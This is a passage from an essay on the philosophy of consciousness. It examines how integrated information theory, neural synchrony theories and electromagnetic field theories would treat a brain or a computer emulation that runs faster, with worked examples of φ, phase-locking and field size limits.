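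The thesis also argues that Mogensen considers the wrong kind of faster thinking. Most of us picture a racing mind, which doesn't seem to make pain worse. But if we sped up a person's mental processes one by one, at some point her thoughts would stop seeming to race and the world would seem to move in slow motion instead. On this view, we would then have sped up the subject herself, not just some of her thoughts, so a minute of pain would happen to more of her and count for more.

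This proposal is harder to dismiss than a claim about racing thoughts. But without a way to tell which processes make up the conscious subject, nobody can say whether a flycatcher has more of those processes per second than a human does.

The thesis relies mainly on a case from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. Someone puts on a headset in an arcade, lives through what feels like decades of love, work and grief, and takes the headset off a few minutes later. Few people would count this as only a few minutes of their lives. The experience also doesn't seem like a false memory, because the player really lived through each part of it.

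But the player also has decades' worth of different experiences, whereas Mogensen's argument is about a pain that stays the same while something else speeds up. We can believe the arcade life was worth decades because so much happened in it, and still doubt that a flycatcher's steady pain is worse than ours because the bird can see a light flicker at 146 Hz.

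## Does integrated information theory fix how long an experience lasts?

Counting moments of experience requires deciding how long one moment lasts. The candidates so far, such as alpha cycles and Herzog's windows, come from experiments on perception and differ severalfold in length. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, includes a rule for finding the right time step in any physical system. In principle the rule gives a definite answer, but nobody can yet apply it to a brain.

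### Cause-effect power

Tononi starts with experience and asks what a physical system must be like to support it, whereas most scientific theories of consciousness start with the brain and try to explain how it produces experience. In *Integrated Information Theory*, Tononi and Boly (2025) list five properties that they think every conceivable experience has: it exists for the subject, is specific, is unified, has definite limits, and has a structure. They then look for physical systems with matching properties. They use "physical" to mean having cause-effect power, the ability to make a difference to something and to have something make a difference to it. They think a conscious system must have this power over itself.

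To measure integrated information, researchers describe a system as a set of units, each either on or off. They then write a transition table, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state the system could be in. In principle, they would fill it in by setting the units to each state in turn and watching what happened, so the table includes states that the system may never enter by itself.

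Integrated information, written φ (phi), measures how much the system works as a whole. To calculate it, researchers replace some connections between units with random noise, then measure how much less the system's current state reveals about its previous and next states. They repeat this for every way of cutting the system into parts. The cut that causes the smallest loss, after an adjustment for how many connections it could sever, sets an upper limit on φ. If any cut causes no loss, φ is zero. For example, two people in separate sealed rooms have no φ as a pair.

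Tononi and Boly conclude that an experience is a structure that exists here and now, not a process or a computation. This conflicts with the step count view and with van Gelder's dynamical hypothesis. A system's φ depends on what its units would do from each possible state, so the system can have a high φ before it takes another step.

### The rule for choosing a time step

The property that matters most for time is definiteness. When you look at a bedroom, you see your whole visual field, not just its left half, and you don't see what is behind your head. Tononi infers that the physical system behind an experience must have equally definite limits. But many overlapping sets of neurons in one brain could have some φ. Under his exclusion postulate, only the one with the highest φ is conscious. He justifies this with the principle of maximal existence, according to which the candidate that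 actually exists is the one that exists the most. Someone could accept that experiences are definite and still doubt that principle.

The same rule selects the system's grain, which is the combination of unit size and update duration that gives the highest φ. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* allows the units to be brain regions, single neurons, molecules or something smaller, and each update to take minutes, milliseconds or microseconds. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to compare the candidate grains. A coarse unit groups several finer units, several of their updates, or both, and it must still have only two states.

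According to integrated information theory, only one timescale matters to the subject's experience, though neuroscientists may need many to explain how the brain works. Suppose the right unit is a group of neurons that counts as "on" if it fires more than five spikes in one time step. If it fires nine spikes instead of eight, or the same eight in a different order, it is still on. The change may affect the rest of the brain, but it can't affect the person's experience unless it eventually switches some unit on or off.

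### How a longer time step can win

Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues (2016), in *Can the macro beat the micro?*, questioned the assumption that the finest description of a system always has the most cause-effect power because it leaves nothing out. Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018), in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, found small networks in which groups of units had more integrated information than the units inside them.

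The 2026 paper updates this work with three networks. One has four units in two pairs. A unit is likely to turn on only if both units in the other pair are on, so each unit has little influence alone. Among sets of individual units, the highest φ is 0.044. If each pair counts as one unit that is on only when both its members are on, the two pairs tend to copy each other, and φ rises to 1.004 without any change in the time step.

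Another network does need a longer time step. It has eight units in two mirror-image halves, each with one output unit. When the right half's output turns on, two units in the left half usually copy it on the next update. The left half's output responds if either of those two is on, so it usually turns on one update later. A signal therefore takes two updates to get from one output to the other. No set of individual units has a φ above 0.135. But if each half counts as one unit, with its state read from its output over two updates, the halves nearly copy each other and φ is 1.118. Marshall and colleagues didn't check every alternative, so another grouping might have a higher φ.

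This example changes the units and the time step together, so the longer step doesn't deserve all the credit. Marshall and colleagues argue that a longer step can never help a single unit, because randomness accumulates. If a unit keeps its state on 90 percent of updates, the chance that it is in its original state after two updates is only

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

However, a revised definition of φ seems to reverse this result. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026), in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, argue that a fully deterministic system has a φ of zero. Such a system has no alternative to what it does next, so from its own perspective it has no difference to make. For a single unit that keeps its state with probability *p* (greater than one half), their formula is

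φ = min{*p* log₂(2*p*), −log₂ *p*}.

The first term is low for a very random unit and the second is low for a very predictable one, so φ peaks in between, at 0.427 when *p* is 0.744. A unit with a *p* of 0.9 has a φ of 0.15. If we look only at every second update, the unit is less predictable. Its *p* falls to 0.82 and its φ rises to 0.29, so the longer time step now has the higher φ.

The revision also changes the result for the smallest of the three networks, which has two units. Under the older definition, φ was 0.005 for the separate units and 0.788 for the pair treated as one unit. Under the new one, Mayner and colleagues find that the separate units have the higher φ at the original noise setting of 0.05, and that the pair does only above 0.096. The two papers came out eleven days apart and share two authors. A system's correct time step therefore depends on a definition that its inventors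 are still revising.

### Thirty milliseconds

Marshall and colleagues suggest the time step for human experience might be about 30 milliseconds. Their estimate assumes that the units are minicolumns, narrow columns of neurons running through the cortex.

They took the 30-millisecond figure from experiments on simultaneity and flicker rather than calculating it from φ. They cite White's 2018 review for these experiments, but White found no consistent support for any frame length. *Why does time feel the way it does?* (Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi, 2024) also uses 30 milliseconds, although it assumes that the units are single neurons. It reports that such experiments give anything from 10 to 60 milliseconds, depending on the task.

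A real calculation is far out of reach. It would require the transition table for the brain's smallest physical parts, which nobody has, and a comparison of every way of grouping those parts. Two units can form one coarser unit in 14 ways if the time step is one update, 65,534 ways if it is two, and about 18 billion billion ways if it is three. Marshall and colleagues accept that in practice their framework can only guide guesses about where to look.

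The 30-millisecond figure therefore isn't evidence for the theory. It would be if someone calculated the best time step from a brain's wiring and then found that people's perception matched it.

### Why time seems to flow

A time step of 30 milliseconds is too short to contain a tune. Comolatti and colleagues explain how someone could still hear several notes in order, even though the experience is shorter than the notes.

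The model is a row of seven units, labelled *a* to *g*. Each unit influences itself and its two neighbours, with six times as strong an influence on the neighbour on one side as on the other. Sound reaches the row through a delay line, a chain that passes each signal along one place at a time. The newest sound drives unit *g*, and sound from about 180 milliseconds earlier drives unit *a*. At any moment the row holds a trace of the last 210 milliseconds. If only *d* and *g* are on, the person hears one note as present and another as just past.

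But something can carry a trace of the past without experiencing the past, as Grush's dented car door showed. Comolatti and colleagues look for the difference in the row's cause-effect power. For each group of units, they find the units whose past state it reveals most about (its cause) and the units whose future state it reveals most about (its effect). In one state of the row, the group *cdef* has its cause in *def* and its effect in *cde*, so the cause is shifted towards the "now" end of the row and the effect towards the "then" end. The other groups that matter show the same shift, and they overlap and contain one another in an orderly pattern. Comolatti and colleagues propose that this pattern is why each moment seems to slip from now towards then. If the connections were equally strong in both directions, causes and effects would line up. They think that grids with such symmetric connections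 underlie our experience of space, which seems extended but doesn't flow.

On this account, the felt duration of a note is the number of shortest moments it contains. All of them are present in a single state of the row, so time can seem to flow without anything moving. The 210 milliseconds is assumed for convenience. If each unit covered 30 milliseconds, a present of three seconds, one of the longer estimates that Comolatti and colleagues cite, would need a row of 100 units.

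The model shows that a lopsided network has a lopsided causal structure, and that this structure matches some features of how time seems to us. A critic can accept the match and still ask why the structure should feel like anything. Any reply depends on the theory's main claim, that a system's cause-effect structure fully accounts for its experience. There is also little direct evidence that the brain contains rows like those in the model. Comolatti and colleagues suggest looking in the auditory cortex, but say that nobody knows which regions support the experience of flow. Their account also leaves out how fast time seems to flow, as when people say that an accident happened in slow motion.

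Another objection is that if every experience takes time, then time should be one of the theory's axioms, its basic properties of experience, like unity or definiteness. Tononi and Boly reply that people can imagine, and even have, experiences that don't seem to flow, so flow can't be essential. This is a good answer if the proposed axiom is about flow, but it is less convincing if the axiom is about duration, because a meditator who loses all sense of passing time may still have an experience that begins and ends.

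### Does brain activity last as long as the experience?

If an experience depends on the present state of the system behind it, brain activity that supports seeing a face should last as long as the person sees the face. The Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, tested this prediction in a study published in *Nature* in 2025. The study compared integrated information theory with global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that we become conscious of something when the brain makes it widely available to its different systems. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance.

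The researchers showed 256 people images such as faces, objects and letters for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and recorded their brain activity using three methods. Integrated information theorists expected areas at the back of the brain to stay active and synchronised with one another for as long as the image was visible. Workspace theorists expected a brief burst of activity involving the front of the brain when the image appeared and another when it vanished.

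Some visual areas responded for longer when the image stayed on the screen for longer, as integrated information theorists had predicted. But the researchers didn't find the lasting synchronisation that the theorists had also predicted. Workspace theory did no better on timing, because the second burst it predicted was mostly missing.

The lasting activity is weaker support than it looks, because visual neurons could keep responding to an image while it is still there, whether or not the person is conscious of it. Comparing images whose display times differ by half a second also can't establish whether experience has a time step of 30 milliseconds.

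### Two units at two speeds

The effect of a whole-system speed-up is easiest to see in a very small system. Suppose that two units, A and B, try to copy each other every 10 milliseconds, and that each succeeds 80 percent of the time. This is their transition table:

| State now | Both off next | Only B on next | Only A on next | Both on next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
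| Only B on | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Only A on | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Both on | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

If both are on, they have a 64 percent chance of both being on next. Now replace the signal from B to A with noise. A becomes a coin toss, so the chance falls to 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent. The theory measures the damage as

0.64 × log₂(0.64/0.40) ≈ 0.43.

The rest of the calculation applies similar formulas to the other cuts and to the units' past states.

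If the units instead copy each other every 10 microseconds, the table stays the same, but "next" now means 10 microseconds later. None of the formulas contains a length of time, so φ stays the same too.

The best time step shrinks with everything else. If we look at the original units only once every 20 milliseconds, each signal has gone to the other unit and back. A's state matches its own earlier state 68 percent of the time and carries no information about B's earlier state. The pair then acts as two separate units, so a step of 10 milliseconds is better than one of 20. In the fast version, a step of 10 microseconds is better than one of 20 for the same reason.

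The same reasoning applies to a brain. If every process in it ran 1,000 times faster, a time step of 30 milliseconds would become 30 microseconds, and seven steps would take 0.21 milliseconds. The causal structure would be the same, so the present would seem just as long. The theory therefore implies that the person would have the same experiences in a thousandth of the clock time.

Physics might have a smallest time step, which would stay the same length when a brain was sped up. If that step were a picosecond (a trillionth of a second), each 30-millisecond state of the brain would span 30 billion steps, and each state of the fast brain only 30 million. The difference would hardly matter as long as the probabilities at the coarser grain stayed the same.

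In Comolatti's model, the delay line is outside the conscious system, so one could speed up without the other. If the row of units ran 1,000 times faster but the delay line didn't, the present would still cover 210 milliseconds of sound, and the row would update about 1,000 times before its contents changed. If the delay line sped up too, the present would cover only 0.21 milliseconds of ordinary sound. That is less than a tenth of one vibration of the A that orchestras tune to, so the person couldn't hear a melody in it.

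### How much experience is in an hour?

None of this settles whether the fast brain has more experience per hour. The theory measures how much consciousness there is with a quantity called Φ. According to *Integrated information theory* (2026), Φ is the sum of the integrated information in all the parts of a cause-effect structure. But that structure belongs to a system in one state, so we need another rule to add up experience over time.

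One option is to count the brain's time steps. An ordinary brain with 30-millisecond steps goes through 120,000 in an hour, and one running 1,000 times faster goes through 120 million. Another option is to multiply Φ by clock time, which gives both brains the same amount per hour. Mogensen's argument about pain supports something like the second option, and the definition of φ doesn't rule it out.

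Counting experiences is also hard because the time steps overlap. Marshall and colleagues define a unit's current state by looking back over the last 30 milliseconds or so, and this window moves forward with every tick of the finest physical clock. Comolatti and colleagues infer that there is in principle a new cause-effect structure at every tick, although most will be nearly identical to the one before. If each counted as a separate experience, the number of experiences in an hour would depend on the length of a tick, and the fast brain would have no more experiences than the slow one unless the ticks sped up too. Counting a structure as new only when it changes seems more natural, but then someone who stares at a blank wall for an hour might have very few experiences, and the count wouldn't be a good measure of how long the hour lasts for her.

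### The woman in the simulated house

The implications for a clock-rate change are very different, because the theory applies to the computer and not to the program. Tononi and Boly hold that present-day computers could do everything we do without having our experiences, which they call "doing without being". Graham Findlay and colleagues argued for this in 2024 by analysing a model of a simple computer, built from on/off units, that simulated another small system. The computer reproduced the other system's behaviour but not its cause-effect structure, and this result didn't depend on which system it was simulating.

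The computer stores the woman's simulated neurons as numbers in its memory. Her brain's connections determine which calculations the processor does, but they don't change how the processor's circuits are connected, and φ depends on those physical connections. Running the program faster might speed up any faint experience the circuits themselves had, but according to the theory, the simulated woman wouldn't experience breakfast at either speed.

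Since the theory allows coarse units and long time steps, one could reply that we can treat all the memory cells representing one simulated neuron as a single unit. The time step could be long enough for the processor to update every neuron once. At that grain, each neuron's state would depend on the states of its neighbours, as in a brain, and the transition table might look the same.

Marshall and colleagues' rules seem to block this. The parts of a coarse unit must affect one another enough to make it a real unit, and memory cells that only store numbers may not do that. Two units also can't share parts or the circuits that carry their influence to other units, because the theory would then count the same cause-effect power twice. An ordinary processor uses the same circuits to update one simulated neuron after another. Those circuits could belong to at most one of the neurons, leaving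 the others with no way to affect anything.

Determinism may also be a problem for conscious computers, because the revised φ is zero for a perfectly predictable system and engineers try to make computers as predictable as possible. But Mayner and colleagues point out that a coarse unit can have real alternatives even if its parts are almost deterministic, because many arrangements of the parts can produce the same coarse state. So having almost deterministic parts doesn't by itself rule out a conscious computer.

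These replies apply to conventional processors. Engineers might instead build a machine with a separate physical circuit for each neuron, and connect the circuits physically as neurons are connected in the brain. If the machine had the same causal structure as the brain, the theory implies that it would have the same experience, and that running all its circuits faster would fit that experience into less clock time. A functionalist will find it hard to accept that the hardware matters in this way, because this machine and a conventional processor could run through the same simulated morning and give the same reports about it.

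### What happens without exclusion?

A functionalist can keep much of the theory and reject the rule that only the highest φ counts. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) takes roughly this approach. It accepts that the relevant grain must be a fact about the system itself and not about how an observer describes it. It argues that a brain and a machine with the same intrinsic structure at that grain share whatever matters for consciousness. On this view, the woman in the simulated house could be conscious, provided that the computer has the same structure as her brain and doesn't merely store a description of it.

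The drawback is that the theory no longer selects a time step. The paper leaves open how to choose the grain, and mentions integrated information, a related measure called effective information, and experiments that manipulate a system's mechanisms as possible guides. If several grains could qualify at once, a brain might support one experience that changes every 30 milliseconds and another that changes every 300. Counting time steps would then give ten times as much experience per hour for the first as for the second, with no reason to prefer either number.

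Exclusion doesn't fully avoid this problem either. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) raises the possibility that a large part of the cortex and a few neurons in a visual area could have exactly the same φ, and the question of which would then be conscious. Under Marshall and colleagues' definition, a conscious system must have more φ than every system it overlaps with, so if two overlapping systems tied for the most φ, neither would be conscious. Exact ties are probably rare in something as noisy as a brain, but near-ties are more worrying. If time steps of 30 and 300 milliseconds had almost the same φ, a slight change in a few synapses could shift the maximum from 30 to 300. The person's experience would then change ten times less often, even though her brain was working almost exactly as before.

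## What would a speed-up do if consciousness is synchronised neural activity?

When a person listens to a friend talk, neurons in different parts of the brain respond to the movement of the friend's face, its colour and the sound of her voice, yet the listener has a single experience of one person speaking. Neuroscientists call the question of how the brain combines these responses the binding problem.

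One proposal is that neurons responding to the same thing fire in step. Varela's cell assemblies form this way, and other theorists propose that synchrony itself helps make neural activity conscious. If so, the effect of a speed-up could depend on how fast the neurons fire in step, or only on whether they stay in step.

### The 40 Hz proposal

Crick and Koch (1990), in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, suggested that attention selects an object and makes the neurons responding to it fire in step at about 40 Hz. This synchrony would bind the object's features into one percept and put it into short-term memory. They used "40 Hz" as a label for frequencies between 35 and 75 Hz, which fall within the range neuroscientists now call gamma (roughly 30 to 90 Hz).

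Some of the evidence came from the visual cortex of cats. When a single bar of light moved across a cat's field of view, two neurons 7 millimetres apart oscillated together at about 50 Hz. When two shorter bars moved separately, the same neurons were less closely synchronised. Most of these experiments used lightly anaesthetised cats, so nobody knew what, if anything, the cats were seeing. However, researchers had found similar oscillations in alert cats.

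Crick and Koch thought that binding mainly required neurons to fire at the same time, and that a rhythm was probably the easiest way to achieve this. In their theory, the only extra information the oscillations carry is which responses belong together.

The thalamus and the cortex send signals back and forth in loops, which can oscillate at about 40 Hz. In a related theory from the 1990s, Rodolfo Llinás and his colleagues proposed that one set of these loops supplies the contents of an experience, such as sights and sounds, and that a more widespread set joins these contents together when both sets are active at once.

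### How synchrony helps neurons communicate

In 2005, Pascal Fries proposed a theory of how synchrony could let one group of neurons influence another. He called it communication through coherence and updated it in *Rhythms for Cognition* (2015).

At 40 Hz, each cycle lasts 25 milliseconds. Once per cycle, inhibitory neurons make the neurons around them harder to excite. Signals from another group of neurons have the most effect if they arrive before this inhibition. They make the receiving neurons fire, which triggers the next wave of inhibition and blocks signals that arrive later. If two groups compete to influence a third, the one whose rhythm is better aligned with the third's succeeds.

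The alignment has to allow for travel time. If signals take 5 milliseconds to arrive, the sending group must fire a fifth of a cycle before the receiving group is most excitable.

Timing also matters because a neuron's response to each signal fades. Suppose that a neuron fires when its voltage rises by 10 millivolts, and that each signal raises it by 6 millivolts, an effect that decays with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. Two signals that arrive together raise the voltage by 12 millivolts, so the neuron fires. If they arrive half a 40 Hz cycle apart, or 12.5 milliseconds, the voltage reaches only

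6 + 6e^(−12.5/10) ≈ 7.7 millivolts,

and the neuron stays silent.

The evidence for this kind of communication is mixed. *I Can't Hear You Both at the Same Time*, a review of how brain regions communicate, cites many studies in which a signal's effect depended on when in the cycle it arrived. It also cites studies that found no such effect on behaviour, and warns against treating every measure of coherence as a sign that two rhythms are aligned. Buzsáki and Schomburg (2015) note in *What does gamma coherence tell us about inter-regional neural communication?* that researchers have measured and interpreted oscillations in many ways.

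Fries's theory is about communication within the brain. The brain also needs to pass signals around when it does things unconsciously, so even if he is right, connecting synchrony with consciousness takes a further argument.

### Is gamma synchrony a mark of consciousness?

When people hear a click, their brains produce a few cycles of a 40 Hz wave. In 1990, Crick and Koch mentioned promising reports that this wave disappears when patients lose consciousness under anaesthesia.

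But Crick and Koch (2003) no longer thought that synchronised firing was sufficient for consciousness. They now described coalitions of neurons that compete to determine what a person is conscious of. Synchrony might help a coalition win, but it might not occur when there is little competition, as when someone looks at a single bar in an empty field. It might also be unnecessary once a coalition has won. If they are right, people can be conscious of something without synchrony.

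Epilepsy provides evidence that synchrony isn't sufficient for consciousness. During an absence seizure, a person briefly stops responding and seems to have no conscious experience, even though large areas of her brain can be synchronised. Drugs that block NMDA receptors, such as the anaesthetic ketamine, can strengthen gamma rhythms. Ketamine is a weaker counterexample, because people often report vivid dreams after taking it.

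Some evidence also suggests that consciousness doesn't require strong gamma synchrony. *Scaling Brain Size, Keeping Timing* (Buzsáki, Logothetis and Singer, 2013) reports that people with schizophrenia have weaker gamma rhythms than other people when they try to recognise faces in incomplete pictures, but they are still conscious. The Cogitate Consortium didn't find the lasting synchronisation that integrated information theorists had predicted would occur while people looked at an image.

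Attention makes the positive evidence harder to interpret. Fries reports that gamma synchrony is stronger and faster for an attended stimulus. People are usually conscious of what they attend to, so gamma synchrony could accompany conscious perception because it helps with attention. Overall, the evidence suggests that gamma synchrony is often useful to the brain, but not that it reliably shows whether someone is conscious.

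### General resonance theory

Tam Hunt, a philosopher and lawyer, and the psychologist Jonathan Schooler give synchrony a much larger role. *The Easy Part of the Hard Problem* (Hunt and Schooler, 2019) starts from panpsychism, the view that all matter has at least some rudimentary experience. Panpsychists face the combination problem, which is to explain why many tiny experiences combine into one mind in a brain but not in a boulder.

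Oscillating things that affect each other strongly enough tend to settle into the same rhythm, as fireflies of some species do when they flash together. Hunt and Schooler call this shared resonance, and propose that it joins the parts into a larger conscious whole by letting them exchange information much faster. In their theory, the parts keep their own simple experiences, which integrated information theory's exclusion postulate wouldn't allow.

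It is unclear why faster communication would merge experiences. Two people can exchange information much faster by telephone than by letter, but we don't usually think that a telephone call turns them into one mind. Hunt and Schooler acknowledge that synchronised systems might not be conscious.

Defenders of the theory explain absence seizures by saying that the synchrony is local or regional and that the rhythms that normally unite the whole brain have broken down. That is possible, but the theory will be hard to test unless they specify in advance which rhythms have to be shared.

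### How far a signal travels in one cycle

Hunt and Schooler also propose a limit on the size of a conscious whole. According to Closer to Truth's *Hunt and Schooler’s General Resonance Theory*, a summary that Hunt has verified, the limit is

*x* = *v*/*f*,

where *v* is the speed of the signals connecting the parts and *f* is the frequency of their shared rhythm. This is how far a signal travels in one cycle. Here are three of the rhythms that Hunt and Schooler list, along with what would happen if the rhythms ran 1,000 times faster but the signals didn't:

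| Rhythm | Signal speed | Frequency | Normal limit | Limit with faster rhythms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 10 m/s | 40 Hz | 25 cm | 0.25 mm |
| Theta | 3 m/s | 5 Hz | 60 cm | 0.6 mm |
| Beta | 0.23 m/s | 25 Hz | 0.92 cm | 0.0092 mm |

A human brain is about 17 centimetres long, so the normal gamma limit is just large enough for it, but a limit of 0.25 millimetres is far too small. The theory allows the parts to be conscious separately, so the brain could still contain experience. A 1.2-litre brain would break up into about 77 million cubes 0.25 millimetres wide. Each might have some simple experience, but none would have the original person's.

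If the signals also travel 1,000 times faster, the gamma limit is 10,000 metres per second divided by 40,000 Hz, which is still 25 centimetres. The theory therefore gives no reason to think speeding up the whole system would break up a mind.

Even at normal speed, the formula can give a limit too small for a whole brain. Gamma rhythms often reach 80 Hz, which would reduce the limit to 12.5 centimetres. Hunt avoids this problem by saying that the slowest shared rhythm sets the boundary. If that rhythm is theta, the limit is 60 centimetres. The brain's rhythms could then run about 3.5 times faster, with signals travelling at the same speed, before the limit fell below 17 centimetres.

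The result also depends on which signals count. Hunt and Schooler think electromagnetic fields are the main seat of consciousness, and according to the Closer to Truth summary, electromagnetic waves cross grey matter at up to 47 kilometres per second. At that speed, a wave travels more than a kilometre per cycle at 40 Hz and about 1.2 metres at 40,000 Hz. The size limit would therefore still be large enough for a brain if the rhythms ran 1,000 times faster, but at normal speed it would be large enough for a whole neighbourhood. Something else, such as the weakness of the fields between people's heads, would have to keep neighbours' minds separate.

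Signals also may not need to cross the whole brain within a cycle. Buzsáki and colleagues describe simulations in which groups of neurons synchronise despite delays between them, provided that at least three groups influence one another and have similar natural frequencies. Andrés Gómez-Emilsson, in *How Mind Dust Becomes More Than Mind Dust*, agrees with Hunt and Schooler that resonance binds experiences together, but argues that topology, the way a field is connected, determines where one mind ends and another begins, rather than resonance.

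### Does the frequency itself matter?

A theorist could hold that consciousness requires synchrony in the gamma rhythm, at about 40 Hz by an ordinary clock. Speeding up the whole system a thousandfold would raise that rhythm to 40,000 Hz, so on this view the person would lose consciousness. But the brain also has very slow rhythms, and one that took 25 seconds per cycle would now run at 40 Hz. The theorist would have to explain why this rhythm couldn't support consciousness instead, presumably because it does a different job. But then the job matters as well as the frequency, and the 40,000 Hz rhythm does the same job that gamma did before the speed-up.

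Buzsáki and colleagues report that most brain rhythms have similar frequencies across mammals, even though brain volume varies by a factor of 17,000, and length therefore by a factor of about 26. This might seem to support a fixed frequency. Large brains keep the frequencies similar partly by using some thicker axons, which carry signals faster. Slow waves cross the human cortex at 1.2 to 7 metres per second, compared with 0.02 to 0.1 in rats.

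Buzsáki and colleagues explain this by other processes that have kept roughly the same speed across species, such as the fading of a neuron's voltage and the contraction of muscles. In a whole-system speed-up, all of these would run faster too. Their evidence therefore supports the view that rhythms have to fit the rest of the body, but gives little support to the view that 40 Hz is special. Theta in the hippocampus is an exception to this constancy, running at 6 to 10 Hz in rodents and 1 to 4 Hz in humans.

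It is more plausible that frequency matters relative to signal delays and the time neurons take to respond. A simple model of two oscillating groups shows why. Let φ be how far one rhythm is ahead of the other, and let Δ*f* be the difference between the frequencies the groups would have by themselves. If *c* is the largest frequency difference that their influence on each other can overcome, then

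dφ/d*t* = 2π(Δ*f* − *c* sin φ).

The groups settle into a shared rhythm when sin φ = Δ*f*/*c*. If their natural frequencies are 40 and 42 Hz and *c* is 4 Hz, then sin φ is 0.5 and one group stays 30 degrees, or a twelfth of a cycle, ahead of the other. If everything runs 1,000 times faster, Δ*f* becomes 2,000 Hz and *c* becomes 4,000 Hz, so φ is still 30 degrees. If the natural frequencies speed up but *c* stays at 4 Hz, sin φ would have to be 500, which is impossible, so the groups can't keep a shared rhythm. On this reading, speeding up the whole system gives the person the same experience in less clock time, while speeding up only the rhythms disrupts the experience.

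Someone could instead hold that synchrony at any frequency is enough for consciousness. Crick and Koch's early theory comes close to this, because it required correlated firing, with the rhythm as a means to it. On this view, speeding up the whole system would again preserve the experience, and so would speeding up the rhythms alone, if the neurons could stay synchronised.

They probably couldn't use that synchrony to communicate, though. At 40,000 Hz, a 5-millisecond delay lasts 200 cycles, so a variation of 0.1 milliseconds shifts a signal's arrival by four cycles. The neuron in the earlier example would also fire whether or not two signals were aligned. Signals half a cycle apart would arrive within 0.0125 milliseconds of each other, so its voltage would still reach almost 12 millivolts.

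None of these readings implies that each gamma cycle is a separate moment of experience. In 2003, Crick and Koch suggested that vision consists of a series of snapshots, but they thought the snapshots varied in length and found no evidence that a regular clock paced them. So counting cycles would be a poor way to measure how much experience the fast brain has.

### Do oscillating variables count?

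In the woman's emulation, a neuron's voltage is a number in memory. During gamma activity, it might rise and fall 40 times per simulated second, or 40,000 times per real second. The memory cells that store the number change in a repeating pattern, but they don't form a physical wave that grows and shrinks with the simulated voltage. An ordinary processor may also update the neurons one after another, so two neurons that fire at the same simulated moment can change in memory at different times.

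This makes no difference if synchrony matters because of what it does. *Phase Difference between Model Cortical Areas Determines Level of Information Transfer* (ter Wal and Tiesinga, 2017) found in a simulation that the alignment between two circuits' rhythms affected how much information passed between them. *Phase-locking patterns underlying effective communication in exact firing rate models* (Reyner-Parra and Huguet, 2022) also used simulated neurons to study how rhythms become aligned. In such programs, the alignment of the variables affects what happens next, as Fries thinks it does in a brain. A functionalist can therefore accept that consciousness requires synchrony and still conclude that the woman is conscious. Raising the clock rate speeds up the simulated rhythms, delays and voltage changes by the same factor, so she would have the same breakfast in 3.6 seconds.

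Hunt and Schooler's theory is about physical fields, and *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia*, which Hunt coauthored, says that it applies to all physical structures. A machine could therefore be conscious if its own fields resonated in the right way, but a program that only calculates a resonance wouldn't be enough. Engineers could instead build physical oscillators that influence one another as the brain's neurons do. To speed up that machine without reducing the size limit, they would also have to make its signals travel faster.

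An ordinary chip does have a physical rhythm, which comes from the clock that times its operations. If the clock ticks 3 billion times per second and signals cross the chip at half the speed of light, a signal travels 5 centimetres per tick. Doubling the clock rate cuts this to 2.5 centimetres, because the signals travel no faster. If the clock's rhythm counted as a shared resonance, changing the clock rate could break up whatever conscious whole the chip formed. But the clock ticks in the same way whether the chip is simulating the woman's breakfast or calculating a payroll, so its rhythm wouldn't give her an experience of breakfast at any speed.

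## What would a speed-up do if consciousness is an electromagnetic field?

When neurons fire in step, their electrical effects add up in the fluid around them, and electrodes on the scalp can pick up the total. Neuroscientists have traditionally treated this electromagnetic field as a by-product of the brain's activity. A few theorists think it is the physical basis of experience, as in general resonance theory. If they are right, the effect of a speed-up on experience depends on how it changes the field.

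### How strong is the brain's field?

A neuron signals by letting charged atoms, called ions, flow through its membrane. These currents change the voltage in the fluid outside the cell. Because the voltage differs from place to place, there is an electric field, which pushes on nearby charges. Researchers measure its strength in millivolts per millimetre (mV/mm), which is the same as volts per metre.

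The electromagnetic field in a living brain is weak. The voltage outside the cells typically changes by less than half a millivolt, while the voltage across a resting neuron's membrane is about 65 millivolts. The field stays below about 5 mV/mm. McFadden (2020), in *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, estimates that a single firing neuron disturbs the field only within about 80 micrometres, a region that contains at most about 200 other neurons.

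Synchrony makes the field much stronger. Suppose 10,000 neurons each contribute one unit to the field at a given location. The total is 10,000 units if they all peak together, but typically around √10,000, or 100, if they peak at random times, because most of the contributions then cancel out. This makes it hard to separate evidence that consciousness depends on fields from evidence that it depends on synchrony.

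### McFadden's theory

Johnjoe McFadden, a geneticist, first proposed his conscious electromagnetic information theory in 2000. He holds that experience is information in the brain's electromagnetic field, provided the information is complex enough and the field can influence what the person does.

McFadden's main argument is about the unity of experience. Suppose a computer searches photographs for a particular actress. Its circuits work out features such as the colour of her hair and the shape of her nose, and pass the results along. By the time the last circuit announces a match, the first may already be working on the next photograph. McFadden concludes that nothing in the computer holds all the information about her face at one moment, and he thinks the same is true of neurons passing signals to one another. A field's value at each point, however, depends on charges throughout the region.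 *Carving Nature at Its Joints* compares this to a person's weight, which depends on the pull of the whole planet without anyone having to calculate it.

The field's value at one point is a sum, and we can't recover the parts from the total. If two neurons raise the voltage there by 3 and 4 units, the total is 7, as it would be if they raised it by 5 and 2. McFadden replies that many phones in different places can receive the same television programme. But each phone receives the programme as a signal that changes over time, and at any instant its aerial registers very little. The field across the whole brain contains far more information than its value at one point, but so does the firing of all the brain's neurons. McFadden needs a further reason to count the field as unified and the neurons as separate.

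He also uses the theory to explain why people struggle to read and hold a conversation at the same time. He suggests that two thoughts in one field interfere like ripples from two stones thrown into a pond. But ripples pass through each other and continue unchanged, and so do electromagnetic waves in ordinary conditions. If one thought disrupts another, it is presumably because neurons respond to the combined field.

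McFadden thinks neurons respond to the brain's electromagnetic field through channels in their membranes that open when the voltage changes. In his account, when someone learns the piano, the field nudges the right neurons towards firing, and the connections between them grow stronger. Eventually they fire correctly without the field's influence, and she can play without thinking about it. McFadden thinks the field's influence on neurons is what we call free will.

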